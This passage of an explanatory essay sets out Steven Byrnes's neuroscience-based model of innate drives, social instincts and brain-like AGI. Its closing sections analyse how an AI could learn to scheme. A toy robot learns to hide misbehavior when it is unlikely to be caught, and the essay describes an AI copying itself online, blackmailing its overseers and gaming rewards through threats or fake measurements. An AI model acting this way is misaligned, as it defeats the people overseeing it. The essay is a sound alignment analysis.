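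Motives and intelligence are not completely separate, because a learner may need some drives to become intelligent. Byrnes expects a young AGI to need curiosity. It may also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, since a system that was merely curious might study patterns in clouds forever. Engineers could probably remove these drives later, because an AI that already understood the world would seek information as a means to its other goals. Kindness seems unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes has known people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, who understood the world perfectly well despite lacking some of the usual social instincts.

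### Does the cortex start out blank?

Byrnes's most general argument for learning from scratch is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. An adult's cortex handles vision, language, movement and planning. If one algorithm does all of this, the differences between regions presumably come from what each has learned, just as engineers can train a transformer to produce text, images or commands for a robot.

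The anatomy partly supports this. The cortex has three layers in some places and six in others, with gradual transitions between them. Byrnes argues that these transitions fit larger and smaller versions of a single algorithm better than two unrelated algorithms, which would have no working versions halfway between them.

Damage early in life shows how flexible the brain is. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain injuries, and some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs. But this flexibility doesn't mean the brain starts blank, because a region might begin with useful innate wiring and still be able to take over another region's work.

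Newborns offer a clearer test, because any useful behavior they haven't learned should come from the steering part. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gradually begins to do so over the first year and beyond. But newborns' behavior is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. It is also hard to rule out learning, because a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds and learning may begin in the womb.

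Another of Byrnes's arguments is based on granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion of them, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. That is under 0.16 bits per cell, far too little to specify each cell's connections separately. If the mixing is random at small scales, the circuits that receive the mixed signals have to learn how to use them. The calculation doesn't prove that the wiring is random, because a simple rule could specify a regular pattern with very few bits. But in fruit flies, the cells with a similar role have different connections in genetically identical individuals.

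Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject the idea that the cortex starts out blank, because they think evolution built specialized mental modules. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex is like an AI model already partly trained at birth. The human cortex has a lot of innate organization. One widely used map divides it into 180 areas, with systematic connections to one another and to the rest of the brain. Byrnes accepts this and compares the innate organization to the architecture that engineers choose before they train a network.

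Byrnes's argument would still work if the cortex had some innate structure. When a commenter raised a related possibility, he discussed predictors that come with some connections already set, so that an animal could flinch properly at birth and still improve with experience. He thought that basically everything important in his series would still hold. His argument about motives requires only that the concepts people care about most are learned, and even a firm believer in innate modules would agree that nobody is born with a concept of dentists. Innate versions of more basic concepts would be a bigger problem for the model. If every human cortex had an innate, fixed group of neurons for "another person is suffering", the genome could connect a drive to it directly, without a trained predictor.

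### Where the cell types are

Since 2023, researchers have been able to compare brain regions by the kinds of cells they contain. They measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells, sort cells with similar activity into types, and find where each type occurs. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven, Kunst and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells from mouse brains into 5,322 clusters and used images of another 4.3 million cells to locate the clusters. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev, Balderrama and colleagues (2023) made a similar atlas by different methods and found remarkably diverse cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus.

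Different areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types of cells, with modest local variation. The striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum follow a similar pattern. Many neuroscientists had instead expected the cortex to be the most diverse region, and one had estimated that it might contain 1,000 types of cells.

Chen and Macosko, who worked on the second atlas, compared the number of neurons in each region with its number of cell types. They describe the relation as a power law:

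number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

Chen and Macosko report that k is below 1 for the learning part and above 1 for the steering part. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if k were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2. They conclude that the learning part grows by repeating a few standard units, while the steering part grows by adding specialized ones. They argue that this makes sense if each innate behavior needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence, in time with breathing.

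The cell counts are more convincing because they were not made to test Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them is less independent, since they thank Byrnes for inspiring their two subsystems and for helping with the writing.

Some details fit less neatly. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, is among the diverse regions, but Byrnes thinks one of its main jobs is to take part in the cortex's learning. Yao and colleagues found fewer cell types in the upper part of the brain than in the lower part, but described those in the upper part as "highly divergent". *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* (Zhang, Pan, Jung and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier survey that found about 100 distinct cell populations in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone. The standard units of the cortex are therefore quite complicated, even if most areas repeat them.

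Counting cell types also can't show whether a region starts out blank. A computer chip with only a few kinds of transistors can run a very specific program, and a cortex with few cell types could likewise have detailed innate wiring. The atlases are good evidence that the genome puts an unusual amount of detail into the hypothalamus and brainstem, but weaker evidence that it leaves the content of the cortex unspecified.

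### Established neuroscience and conjecture

Byrnes jokes that there is never a consensus in neuroscience, but some parts of his model are much closer to one than others.

| Part of the model | Standing |
|---|---|
| The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for drives and reflexes | Mainstream |
| Dopamine carries something like a reward prediction error | Mainstream, with details in dispute |
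| All of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm | A familiar hypothesis with supporters and opponents |
| The cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch | Some researchers would agree, but few discuss it explicitly |
| Hundreds or more thought assessors connect learned ideas to innate reactions | Byrnes's conjecture, with suggestive evidence |
| A single valence signal keeps or discards whole thoughts | Byrnes's conjecture, which extends standard ideas about reinforcement learning |

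Byrnes asked an experienced neuroscientist for an up-to-date reference on which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and the neuroscientist named a book from 25 years earlier. The closest match Byrnes has found to his own division is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a little-noticed 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms. It separates "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" parts of the brain at roughly the same boundary.

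He has also changed where he draws the boundary himself. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, an early post, he contrasted the neocortex with everything beneath it. A year later he had moved almost everything except the hypothalamus and brainstem to the learning side, and in 2024 he returned the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, to the steering side. Such changes are a good sign in someone learning the anatomy, but they also show that the theory can accommodate a good deal of contrary evidence about any one structure.

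In Byrnes's account, the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both a learning part and a steering part half a billion years ago. Readers sometimes mistake this model for the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian one.

### Rival accounts of what language models lack

Beren Millidge, who has also applied neuroscience to AI alignment, disagrees with Byrnes's view that the cortex runs an undiscovered, more powerful algorithm. He thinks machine learning has already found most of the cortex's tricks. If so, the remaining differences between the cortex and a large neural network may come mostly from scale, training data and rewards.

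Some of Byrnes's evidence also supports Millidge. If the cortex can handle both vision and language because it uses a single general method, then the fact that transformers can handle both is relevant too. In an Asterisk essay sympathetic to Byrnes, Marblestone writes that AI has "substantially mastered" two of its three main ingredients, network architectures and learning rules. O'Reilly works at the same institute as Byrnes, but in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), O'Reilly requires any adequate theory of the neocortex to approximate a learning algorithm "known to scale to human-level intelligence", which implies that researchers already know of one.

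People learn from far fewer words than language models do, which is evidence for Byrnes's view. Someone who heard one word every waking second would have heard about 600 million words by age 30, whereas companies train leading language models on trillions. Together with people's lifelong learning, this gap suggests that the cortex has at least one important trick that language models lack. But part of the gap may exist because people also learn from what they see and do.

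A third view is that language models lack something like the steering part. Developers usually train a language model first and then adjust it with a reward model based on people's ratings of its answers. Brains, by contrast, have many opposing drives from the start, and Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align because it has nothing comparable. Marblestone likewise considers training signals the most neglected ingredient of AI.

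This view could explain why a language model shows little initiative or persistence of its own, but it explains a lack of intelligence less convincingly. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Frogs have a working hypothalamus and brainstem but seem to lack a large learning part.

If Millidge is right, there is no undiscovered cortical algorithm for a small group of researchers to stumble on, and the sudden jump that Byrnes fears becomes less likely. But the question of what to reward would become more urgent, because developers could add drives to networks they already know how to build.

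## How innate drives could produce compassion and concern for approval

People often feel good because a friend is happy. In Byrnes's model, that good feeling has to come from the hypothalamus or brainstem, which contain no knowledge of friends. Everything a woman knows about her friend Zoe is in her cortex, as patterns of activity she learned during her life. Byrnes compares this knowledge to unlabeled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". As with the fear of dentists, the genome can't directly connect a drive to these learned patterns.

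Knowing roughly what kind of thought is active doesn't help much either. A man who hears that Xiu finds him cute will react differently than if he hears that Fang does, although both statements are speech and involve much the same brain regions. This puzzle had baffled Byrnes since 2019 and was a large part of why he taught himself neuroscience. His 2024 sketch, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, offers a possible answer, and he rewrote its central sections in May 2026.

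### How the brainstem might detect another person's feelings

Suppose Zoe walks into a room, smiling, and Ana looks up. Ana's brainstem has crude innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. They work like the circuit that makes people jump at spiders, which also reacts to centipedes and can miss an odd-looking spider that sits still. Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have innate behaviors, such as mating, fighting and huddling, that they direct at their own species. He thinks the detectors trigger a "social attention reflex", a fast and involuntary shift of attention toward the other person.

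The detectors work only when someone is present, so Ana's brain also has trained predictors, like the ones that learn to trigger dread of the dentist's drill. They learn which patterns in her cortex tend to be active when the reflex occurs. Later, a message from Zoe or a memory of her can set off the reflex when Ana is alone. Her brainstem now has a signal that roughly means "I am thinking about a person".

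The brainstem infers how that person feels from what Ana has learned about her own feelings. Her cortex forms concepts such as pleasure and anger from signals inside her body. Another predictor, which Byrnes calls an "interoceptive concept finder", learns which of these concepts are active when her hypothalamus registers actual pleasure. It learns only while she pays attention to her own body. If it also learned while she sat calmly reading about a furious hero, it would begin to lose the connection between the concept of anger and real anger.

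Ana has noticed that she smiles when she is pleased, so her concept of smiling is linked to her concept of pleasure. When Zoe comes in, the reflex briefly turns Ana's attention away from her own body, and her concepts of feelings no longer have to match what she feels. Seeing Zoe smile can then weakly activate Ana's concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds to it. A gate in the brainstem, which opens only during the reflex, passes the result on as a new signal that this person seems pleased. The process takes a fraction of a second and requires no deliberate effort to see things from Zoe's point of view.

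The predictor has to stop learning during the reflex, or it would soon stop responding to other people. Suppose Zoe's smile makes it predict 4 units of pleasure, while Ana feels none. The prediction stays at 4 if learning is switched off, but with the learning rate of 0.5 from the dentist example, it would fall to 2 after one smile, 1 after two and about 0.004 after ten.

If Byrnes is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. Ana can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but Ana's hypothalamus has signals for pain, warmth and alertness, not for saxophones. The theory also doesn't require an innate ability to read facial expressions, which Byrnes considers an advantage because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

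One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with actually being happy. If it did, the reader argued, people could please themselves all day by telling themselves that everyone was happy. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share a concept, and that feelings work the same way. He added that people generally can't make themselves believe that a sad friend is happy, because what they know limits what they can think. Readers can't judge one step of his argument, though, because he would not explain why merely wishing to believe it brings no reward. He said that would reveal details of brain algorithms he prefers to keep private.

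### One circuit and four kinds of reward

The signal "this person seems pleased" doesn't yet make Ana care. Byrnes proposes a further circuit that turns it into reward. Its effect depends on whether Ana's brain currently classes the person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much her alertness jumps when she notices the person. He describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but a simple formula captures most of it:

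reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, with displeasure as a negative number. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the jump in alertness, or arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose Ana regards her neighbor and her boss as friends (f = 1), and both look unhappy (p = −0.5). If a is 0.2 for the neighbor and 0.8 for the boss, Ana gets a reward of −0.1 from the neighbor and −0.4 from the boss. If she comes to regard the boss as an enemy (f = −1), the same unhappy face gives her a reward of +0.4.

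The same circuit can make Ana want to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone looks her in the eye, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. Her brain therefore gets many of its rewards when Zoe is both pleased and thinking about Ana. Over time, Ana comes to want Zoe to feel good about her.

In *Social drives 1*, published in November 2025, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

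| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval reward: I want my friends to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

Byrnes has the impression that strong sympathy and a strong wish for approval often don't occur in the same person, although they should if one circuit produces both. He attributes this to differences in when the circuit fires. Suppose a woman glimpses other people 50 times a day, with an arousal of 0.1 each time, and makes eye contact ten times, with an arousal of 0.9. Eye contact then accounts for 9 of the 14 units of arousal, or 64%, and she will mostly learn to seek approval. If each glimpse raised her arousal by 0.5 instead, eye contact's share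 would drop to 26%, and she would mostly learn compassion.

Byrnes suggests that many autistic people are closer to the second case, because they react strongly to people nearby but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He also guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, give status more weight relative to compassion than other people do. Psychologists could check this, but he has not done so.

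Some readers found the division into friends and enemies too simple. A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people envy close friends who outdo them, admire competitors they dislike, and feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes answered a similar question about "frenemies" by saying that a person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on which of their traits one is thinking about, and that the brain can switch quickly between the two. On this account, a soldier who notices an enemy's wound before his uniform might well feel compassion. But this kind of explanation can fit almost any mixture of feelings after the fact, unless someone can measure the switch independently.

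Byrnes is much less sure of this circuit than of the detectors and predictors. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but writes that evolution could equally well have produced two, three or seven circuits.

### Sympathy and how people avoid it

Sympathy reward makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad, even if the friend is far away. Its most obvious effect is to make people want to help. Byrnes thinks it also influences moral reasoning and is a large part of why people find the principle that we should prevent suffering appealing.

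But helping is only one way to end the unpleasantness. Ana can also stop the circuit from producing it, and Byrnes lists several ways that this happens:

- She looks away or thinks about something else.
- She looks at the sufferer without really seeing a person, perhaps by focusing on a deformity or by thinking of him as a machine.
- She comes to see him as an enemy, so that his suffering feels good.
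- She decides that he is unimportant, which lowers her arousal.
- She persuades herself that he is doing fine.

These can happen by accident, but Byrnes argues that sympathy gives people a motive for them. If he is right, a slaveholder who insisted that slaves were contented may have felt some sympathy and been trying to escape it, since someone who felt none would have had less need of the excuse.

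Stronger sympathy therefore doesn't always lead to more help. In a comment on the companion post, *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares a distressed person to litter in a park. Someone bothered by a single piece of litter may pick it up, but will walk to another part of the park to avoid a dumpster's worth of smelly trash. This suggests that people with moderate sympathy might help more than those with very little or an overwhelming amount. It would also explain why some people who work with trauma victims burn out and quit.

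Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away. He suggests that they keep looking partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, partly because anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, and partly out of love and a general interest in people. These explanations are plausible, but with so many drives on each side, the theory can't predict whether a particular person will help or look away.

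Sympathy can also go to the wrong targets. Byrnes gives the silly example of concern for the welfare of teddy bears and the real one of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA in 2022. Even when the target is right, sympathy responds to how people feel, not what they want, so it gives Ana some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually outweighs this motive. Sympathy can also lead her to help one person at another's expense, and people can exploit it by pretending to be upset.

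Byrnes uses sympathy to explain a pattern of blame that the blogger Jai calls the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics". People condemn someone who gets involved with a problem and only partly solves it, but ignore everyone who did nothing. Byrnes argues that we learn from childhood to value allies who are visibly upset by our troubles. Someone who deals calmly with a person in need and then leaves doesn't look like such an ally, while someone who was never there gives no evidence either way. Byrnes adds, though Jai's summary doesn't mention it, that someone who fails but sobs on television about not being able to do more gets credit. We would expect this if observers are judging sympathy and not results.

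### Approval, norms and status

Approval reward makes us feel good when friends and people we admire have positive feelings about us, and bad when their feelings are negative. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes traces a wide range of behavior to it. People want credit for helping and fear blame for doing harm. They want others to like and admire them, which we call wanting status. They also follow norms, but mainly those of people whose opinion matters to them. A 13-year-old, for example, copies 17-year-olds but ignores or openly defies the norms of 40-year-olds.

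The circuit doesn't determine what the norms are. Depending on the company people keep, approval reward can make them honest or ruthless, clean or disheveled. A group can come to care deeply about something nearly arbitrary because each member cares what the others think. Byrnes thinks even people who pride themselves on defying convention are almost always following other norms, perhaps those of a historical figure or movie character they admire.

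The same reward leads people to tell comforting lies, compete for credit and pretend not to have noticed problems. It also helps explain why powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers. Powerful people enjoy approval and can choose their company, and the people around them are especially eager to please someone important. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but he has felt a strong pull to impress the few famous people he has met and admires.

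Imagining someone's approval gives people a weaker version of the reward they get from receiving it. Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, or about once every six waking seconds. This is a guess, and his evidence comes from introspection. When someone important to him praises a blog post, he feels an urge to reread it, and he has realized that he is imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph. He identifies this kind of reward with pride.

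Imagined approval can also discourage misbehavior that nobody will discover. Even if Alice is certain that Bob will never find out what she did, she may still feel uneasy, much as she would sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Byrnes thinks this effect clearly exists in the short term but may be very small. By the learning rule in the dentist example, her unease should fade if she keeps getting away with the misbehavior. This fading matters when deciding whether to give an AI such a drive.

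Byrnes's theory also offers an explanation of sociopathy. If sociopaths have unusually low arousal, a is small in the formula, so sympathy and concern for approval both become weak while hunger stays the same. The psychologist Martha Stout regards frequent appeals for pity as a warning sign of sociopathy. Byrnes reasons that seeking pity has a drawback for most people, because they would rather be admired, but has none for a sociopath.

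A harder case for the theory came from a reader who reported almost no concern for others' distress but a very strong wish to be liked. According to the theory, low arousal should weaken both. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel concern without noticing it, or might have learned to suppress it because it was once so painful. The reader recalled very intense emotions in childhood and found suppression plausible, but thought that a wish to help had never developed. One person's recollections can't settle the question, but researchers could test whether a single circuit produces both drives by measuring arousal in people with different combinations of the two.

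Another reader pointed out a gap in the explanation of norms. Approval reward can keep people punishing dishonesty once punishment is common, because they expect others to approve. But if nobody had ever punished dishonesty, nobody would expect approval for it, and the practice would never begin.

Byrnes replied with a two-step story. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents must choose one. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice's brain shifts Beth toward "enemy", and Alice gets angry. Everyone learns from many such scenes that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike. Later, Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty. Carol can show that she values it too by getting angry at Ella, who has lied. The reader found this plausible, but it depends on the mechanism that moved Beth from friend to enemy, which Byrnes admits he has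 not worked out. This gap is serious because the same mechanism determines whether Ana wants Zoe to be happy or to suffer.

### Why the hunger striker's ideal beats hunger

Byrnes traces both a hunger striker's wish for freedom and her hunger to innate drives. In June 2026 he rewrote his explanation of why the two are so unequally matched. When someone is both hungry and sleepy, the stronger feeling usually wins. But a hunger striker might plan ahead by throwing out all the food in the house, announcing the strike in public or asking friends to help her keep to it. Such plans nearly always serve her wish for freedom rather than her hunger, and it is not obvious why.

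Byrnes answers that such plans require the striker to think about herself, and people strongly associate thoughts about themselves with how they look to others. When she pictures herself holding out, she also pictures people admiring her, and feels pride. When she pictures herself giving in, she feels shame, so both feelings strengthen her resolve to continue the strike, while nothing similar strengthens her urge to eat.

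Suppose that eating scores 6 for a hunger striker and continuing the strike scores 4. If she thinks only about the food in front of her, she will eat. Now suppose she plans the next day the evening before, and pride adds 5 to the thought of holding out while shame takes 5 from the thought of giving in. Holding out now scores 9 and giving in scores 1, so she throws out the food. Eating would score 6 again the next morning, but she has no food left in the house.

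People also use foresight to satisfy hunger, as when a family fills its freezer for the winter. This fits the explanation, because storing food isn't shameful. Foresight works against hunger only when the plan to eat looks bad to people whose opinion the eater cares about.

The same mechanism could explain why the striker regards the wish for freedom as part of herself and hunger as an intrusion. Byrnes argues that people identify with the desires they feel good about having, and that social approval strongly influences which desires those are. He gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire people who spend time outdoors, she will say she skipped her walk because she is addicted to a book, whereas if they admire well-read people, she will blame her restlessness for keeping her from reading.

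On this account, ideals can rest on more than a desire for approval. The striker may have first cared out of sympathy for people who are not free, and Byrnes allows that thoughts about oneself can feel good for nonsocial reasons. But the account does predict that her self-control would weaken if everyone she admired came to think the strike was foolish. A striker who held out anyway would count against it, unless she admired someone else who would have approved. Such an exception is easy to find because Byrnes includes historical figures and fictional characters among the people she might admire.

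### What experiments on rodents support

As far as Byrnes knows, no one has found the neurons he thinks separate friends from enemies. He guesses they form two of the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied yet. Evidence for the general idea comes from studies, mostly in mice, of cell groups that control other social behavior.

Several of these experiments used optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on through an optical fiber. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used it to stimulate part of the ventromedial hypothalamus in male mice, which made the mice attack females, castrated males and an inflated glove. Many neurons there that were active during attacks were suppressed during mating.

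In 2014 Zheng Wu and colleagues studied a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. When the researchers switched on the neurons, these males stopped attacking the pups and groomed them. Destroying the neurons severely impaired parental care in both sexes.

Dedicated neurons seem to regulate the need for company. In 2025 Ding Liu and colleagues described two groups of neurons in the same general region of the mouse hypothalamus. One is active while a mouse is isolated and drives it to seek company, and the other is active when the mouse rejoins others and signals that it has had enough. The researchers also found that mice need touch to satisfy this drive.

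These results support Byrnes's claim that the genome builds specific circuits for both kind and hostile behavior. The two groups that control the need for company resemble the pair he proposes for friend and enemy, which he modeled on the neurons for hunger and fullness. The importance of touch also fits his idea that social drives depend on simple sensory detectors. But none of these experiments required a mouse to respond to another animal's feelings. A mouse that attacks a glove is directing an innate action at the wrong target, which doesn't show that it wanted anyone to suffer.

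Experiments on helping are more relevant to compassion. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues in which rats opened a restraint to free a trapped rat. They freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. He also cites a 2015 study by Cristina Márquez and colleagues in which rats in a maze tended to choose the arm that gave food to both themselves and a partner.

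Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit. Rats might squeak in a certain way when happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding. He also knew of no evidence that rats make flexible plans to harm rats they dislike, as opposed to threatening or attacking them on the spot. Rodents may therefore have only the compassionate half of the circuit, or neither half.

The evidence in people is much thinner. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain has occasionally produced shame or extreme generosity, but that doesn't reveal what normally activates those regions. Byrnes cites no human experiments that test the gate, the reflex that opens it or the switch between friend and enemy. He proposes that researchers first find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, then trace its signals and study each group of cells that receives them. A complete wiring diagram of a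 mouse brain would also help, and he thinks researchers could produce one within years.

### Could people learn to care without such drives?

In a 2023 essay, Beren Millidge argues that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, and he doubts that it needed to evolve for its social benefits. For example, Ana has learned that a burned hand is bad. When she sees Zoe burn hers, the situation resembles Ana's own burn, so Ana's brain scores it as bad too.

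Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that look alike, such as tofu and feta. Zoe's burn doesn't hurt Ana, so Ana's brain should learn to tell the two situations apart and stop reacting to Zoe's. The falling predictions in the smile example show how quickly this could happen.

Both views hold that Ana responds to Zoe's feelings through predictors trained on her own feelings. Byrnes adds that evolution must have produced a way to switch off learning at the right moments, so that this response isn't unlearned. His account also explains cruelty more easily, because his circuit can make an enemy's pain feel good. If empathy were only a side effect of similarity, an enemy's burn should still feel somewhat bad, and something else would have to explain the pleasure.

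People often feel bad about betraying someone even when they suffer no consequences. This is easier to explain if they care about others' feelings intrinsically than if they have no special drive and learn to be kind only because friendly people get help and praise nearly everywhere. Byrnes agrees that a perfectly selfish planner could gain every advantage that approval reward brings by acting as if it had the drive whenever that was useful. But such a planner would stop being kind once kindness no longer benefited it.

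Researchers who study norms disagree about how much of morality people inherit. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the view that humans have psychological machinery dedicated to learning norms, following them and punishing people who break them. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the specialized parts of this psychology come from culture. In her account, people inherit general learning processes that serve many purposes in many species, and children learn to think explicitly about norms through contact with other people.

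Byrnes's position is between these two. Like Heyes, he proposes no innate machinery specific to norms and thinks people learn what the norms are and how to enforce them. But he thinks people inherit a drive that makes them care about others' opinions. A purely cultural account has to explain why children care about their elders' approval. General rewards such as food might explain this at first, since the adults who praise a child also feed it.

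Byrnes also cites heritability research in support of innate drives. It suggests to him that adults from the same culture differ in personality mostly because their drives differ in strength, and much less because of how their parents raised them. This is evidence against the idea that upbringing determines how much a person cares about others. It is weaker evidence that the drives are specifically social, because inherited differences in general traits such as arousal or fearfulness could also make some people kinder than others.

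Others think that people reach moral conclusions through reason. Byrnes responds that if the hunger striker says she values freedom because it lets people choose their own lives, he can ask why she cares about that, and so on. Each answer relies on something else she already cares about, and he concludes that the answers must eventually end with something that simply feels good or bad. Reason can still change her mind by showing her that two of her values conflict or that a policy she supports will hurt people. A philosopher who thinks reason alone can motivate action would reject Byrnes's conclusion, and the rodent experiments don't refute that view.

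## Designing a reward function for a brain-like AGI

Human drives are evidence that some reward function can produce compassion. But programmers usually reward an AI for what it does, and Byrnes argues that this would make a brain-like AGI dangerous. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward actions and results, never on what the AI is thinking. (Behaviorism was a school of psychology that studied animals' outward behavior and refused to discuss their thoughts.) Examples include a video game score and a rating from a network that has learned to predict which answers people will like.

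In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that all behaviorist reward functions will eventually lead a brain-like AGI to scheme, meaning that it will pretend to cooperate while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible. His claim is about what the AI wants, so an AI that behaves well forever because it never finds a chance is still scheming.

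### How punishment can teach concealment

Suppose the toy-tidying robot earns an extra point for finishing quickly, and learns that the quickest way to clear the floor is to shove the toys under the sofa. Its owner takes away 10 points whenever she catches it doing this. Hiding the toys therefore earns the robot 1 point more than tidying properly if she doesn't notice, and 9 points less if she does.

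The robot's critic keeps one score for hiding toys and another for getting caught, and adds them when both apply. After each attempt, it calculates the error in its prediction and changes each score that applied by half that amount. Both scores start at 0. The owner catches the robot on every other attempt, beginning with the first.

| After | Score of hiding toys | Score of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
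| 1 catch and 1 escape | −1.75 | −4.50 |
| 3 of each | −0.55 | −6.91 |
| 5 of each | +0.13 | −8.26 |
| 10 of each | +0.79 | −9.59 |
| 20 of each | +0.99 | −9.98 |

At first the punishment seems to work, because the robot dislikes hiding toys. But each time it hides toys without getting caught, that dislike weakens, and it gradually learns to dislike getting caught instead. Eventually the robot values a plan to hide toys at 1 − 10q, where q is its estimate of the chance of getting caught, so it will hide them whenever q is below 10%. A penalty of 100 points would lower that limit to about 1%, but the robot would still like hiding toys.

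The owner could set a trap, which AI researchers call a honeypot, by pretending to leave the house. A robot that falls for it learns to estimate q more carefully, but goes on liking hidden toys. Byrnes compares it to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead, the front door open and a bus waiting outside, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. Byrnes recommends honeypots for checking what an AI wants, but doesn't think they can change what it wants.

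Byrnes expects the lesson to apply to far more than small offenses. An AI that secretly copied itself onto the internet would have what he calls a "friend on the outside". The copy could steal money, buy computing power or blackmail the people who set the reward, which would help with almost any goal, from winning video games to writing a scientific paper. Byrnes compares the AI to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then sincerely wants to go to outer space. Adults can hardly prevent that wish, even though they can easily prevent the trip.

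### Where the argument could fail

The robot learns to like hiding toys only because its owner doesn't always catch it. If the owner did, both scores would stay at −4.5, and the robot would avoid hiding toys even when alone. Byrnes thinks developers can't catch every misbehavior, because there is no sharp line between misbehavior and behavior that nobody would punish. For example, flattery gradually becomes manipulation, and failing to mention a minor problem gradually becomes covering one's tracks.

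To learn that it can get away with hiding toys, the robot also has to keep hiding them after being punished. In the table it does so on a fixed schedule, but a robot that acted on its own scores would stop after the first punishment. Byrnes answers that an AI can't learn to follow rules without sometimes breaking them, so it will have some small successes along the way. This makes his conclusion plausible but not certain, since an early dislike of breaking rules might last.

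Others hope that an AI will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will know". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs can already learn rules with exceptions, for example that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection in the comments. Developers reward an AI for what it did over a limited period. Secretly gathering power takes a long time to produce benefits, so training will not reinforce it if the period is short. Shah favors a method called MONA, which rewards each step for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer finds it, so that the AI gains nothing from a scheme whose benefits come later. Byrnes thinks an AI trained this way would be too limited to count as AGI. He also doubts that short training periods would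 limit a brain-like AGI's plans, because people plan far beyond anything they have experienced, as his ten-year-old son does with his 30-year career plan.

Shah thought the argument supported "this might happen" but not "this is doomed". He added that imperfect AI assistants could still help with oversight, as long as the AI in training couldn't systematically exploit them. He thought Byrnes assumed that a hostile AI would be nearly flawless and a helpful one full of weaknesses. In response, Byrnes rewrote part of the post and conceded that such assistants might limit how far an AI slides toward scheming, but he kept his conclusion. Shah's wording fits the evidence better, because the arithmetic shows how an AI could come to like small, unnoticed offenses, but nobody has tested whether a brain-like learner would generalize from them to taking over the world.

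### Three proposals that Byrnes rejects

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, proposed a reward scheme for future AI in the book chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect powerful agents to learn mostly from their own experience, and Byrnes agrees. In their scheme, a network turns a user's goal into a reward based on measurements of the world. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if she wants to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the reward accordingly.

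Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an AI could earn all of these rewards in horrible ways. It could threaten to kill the user unless she exercises, or attach her step counter to a paint shaker to inflate her step count. An AI with five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to steal money for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

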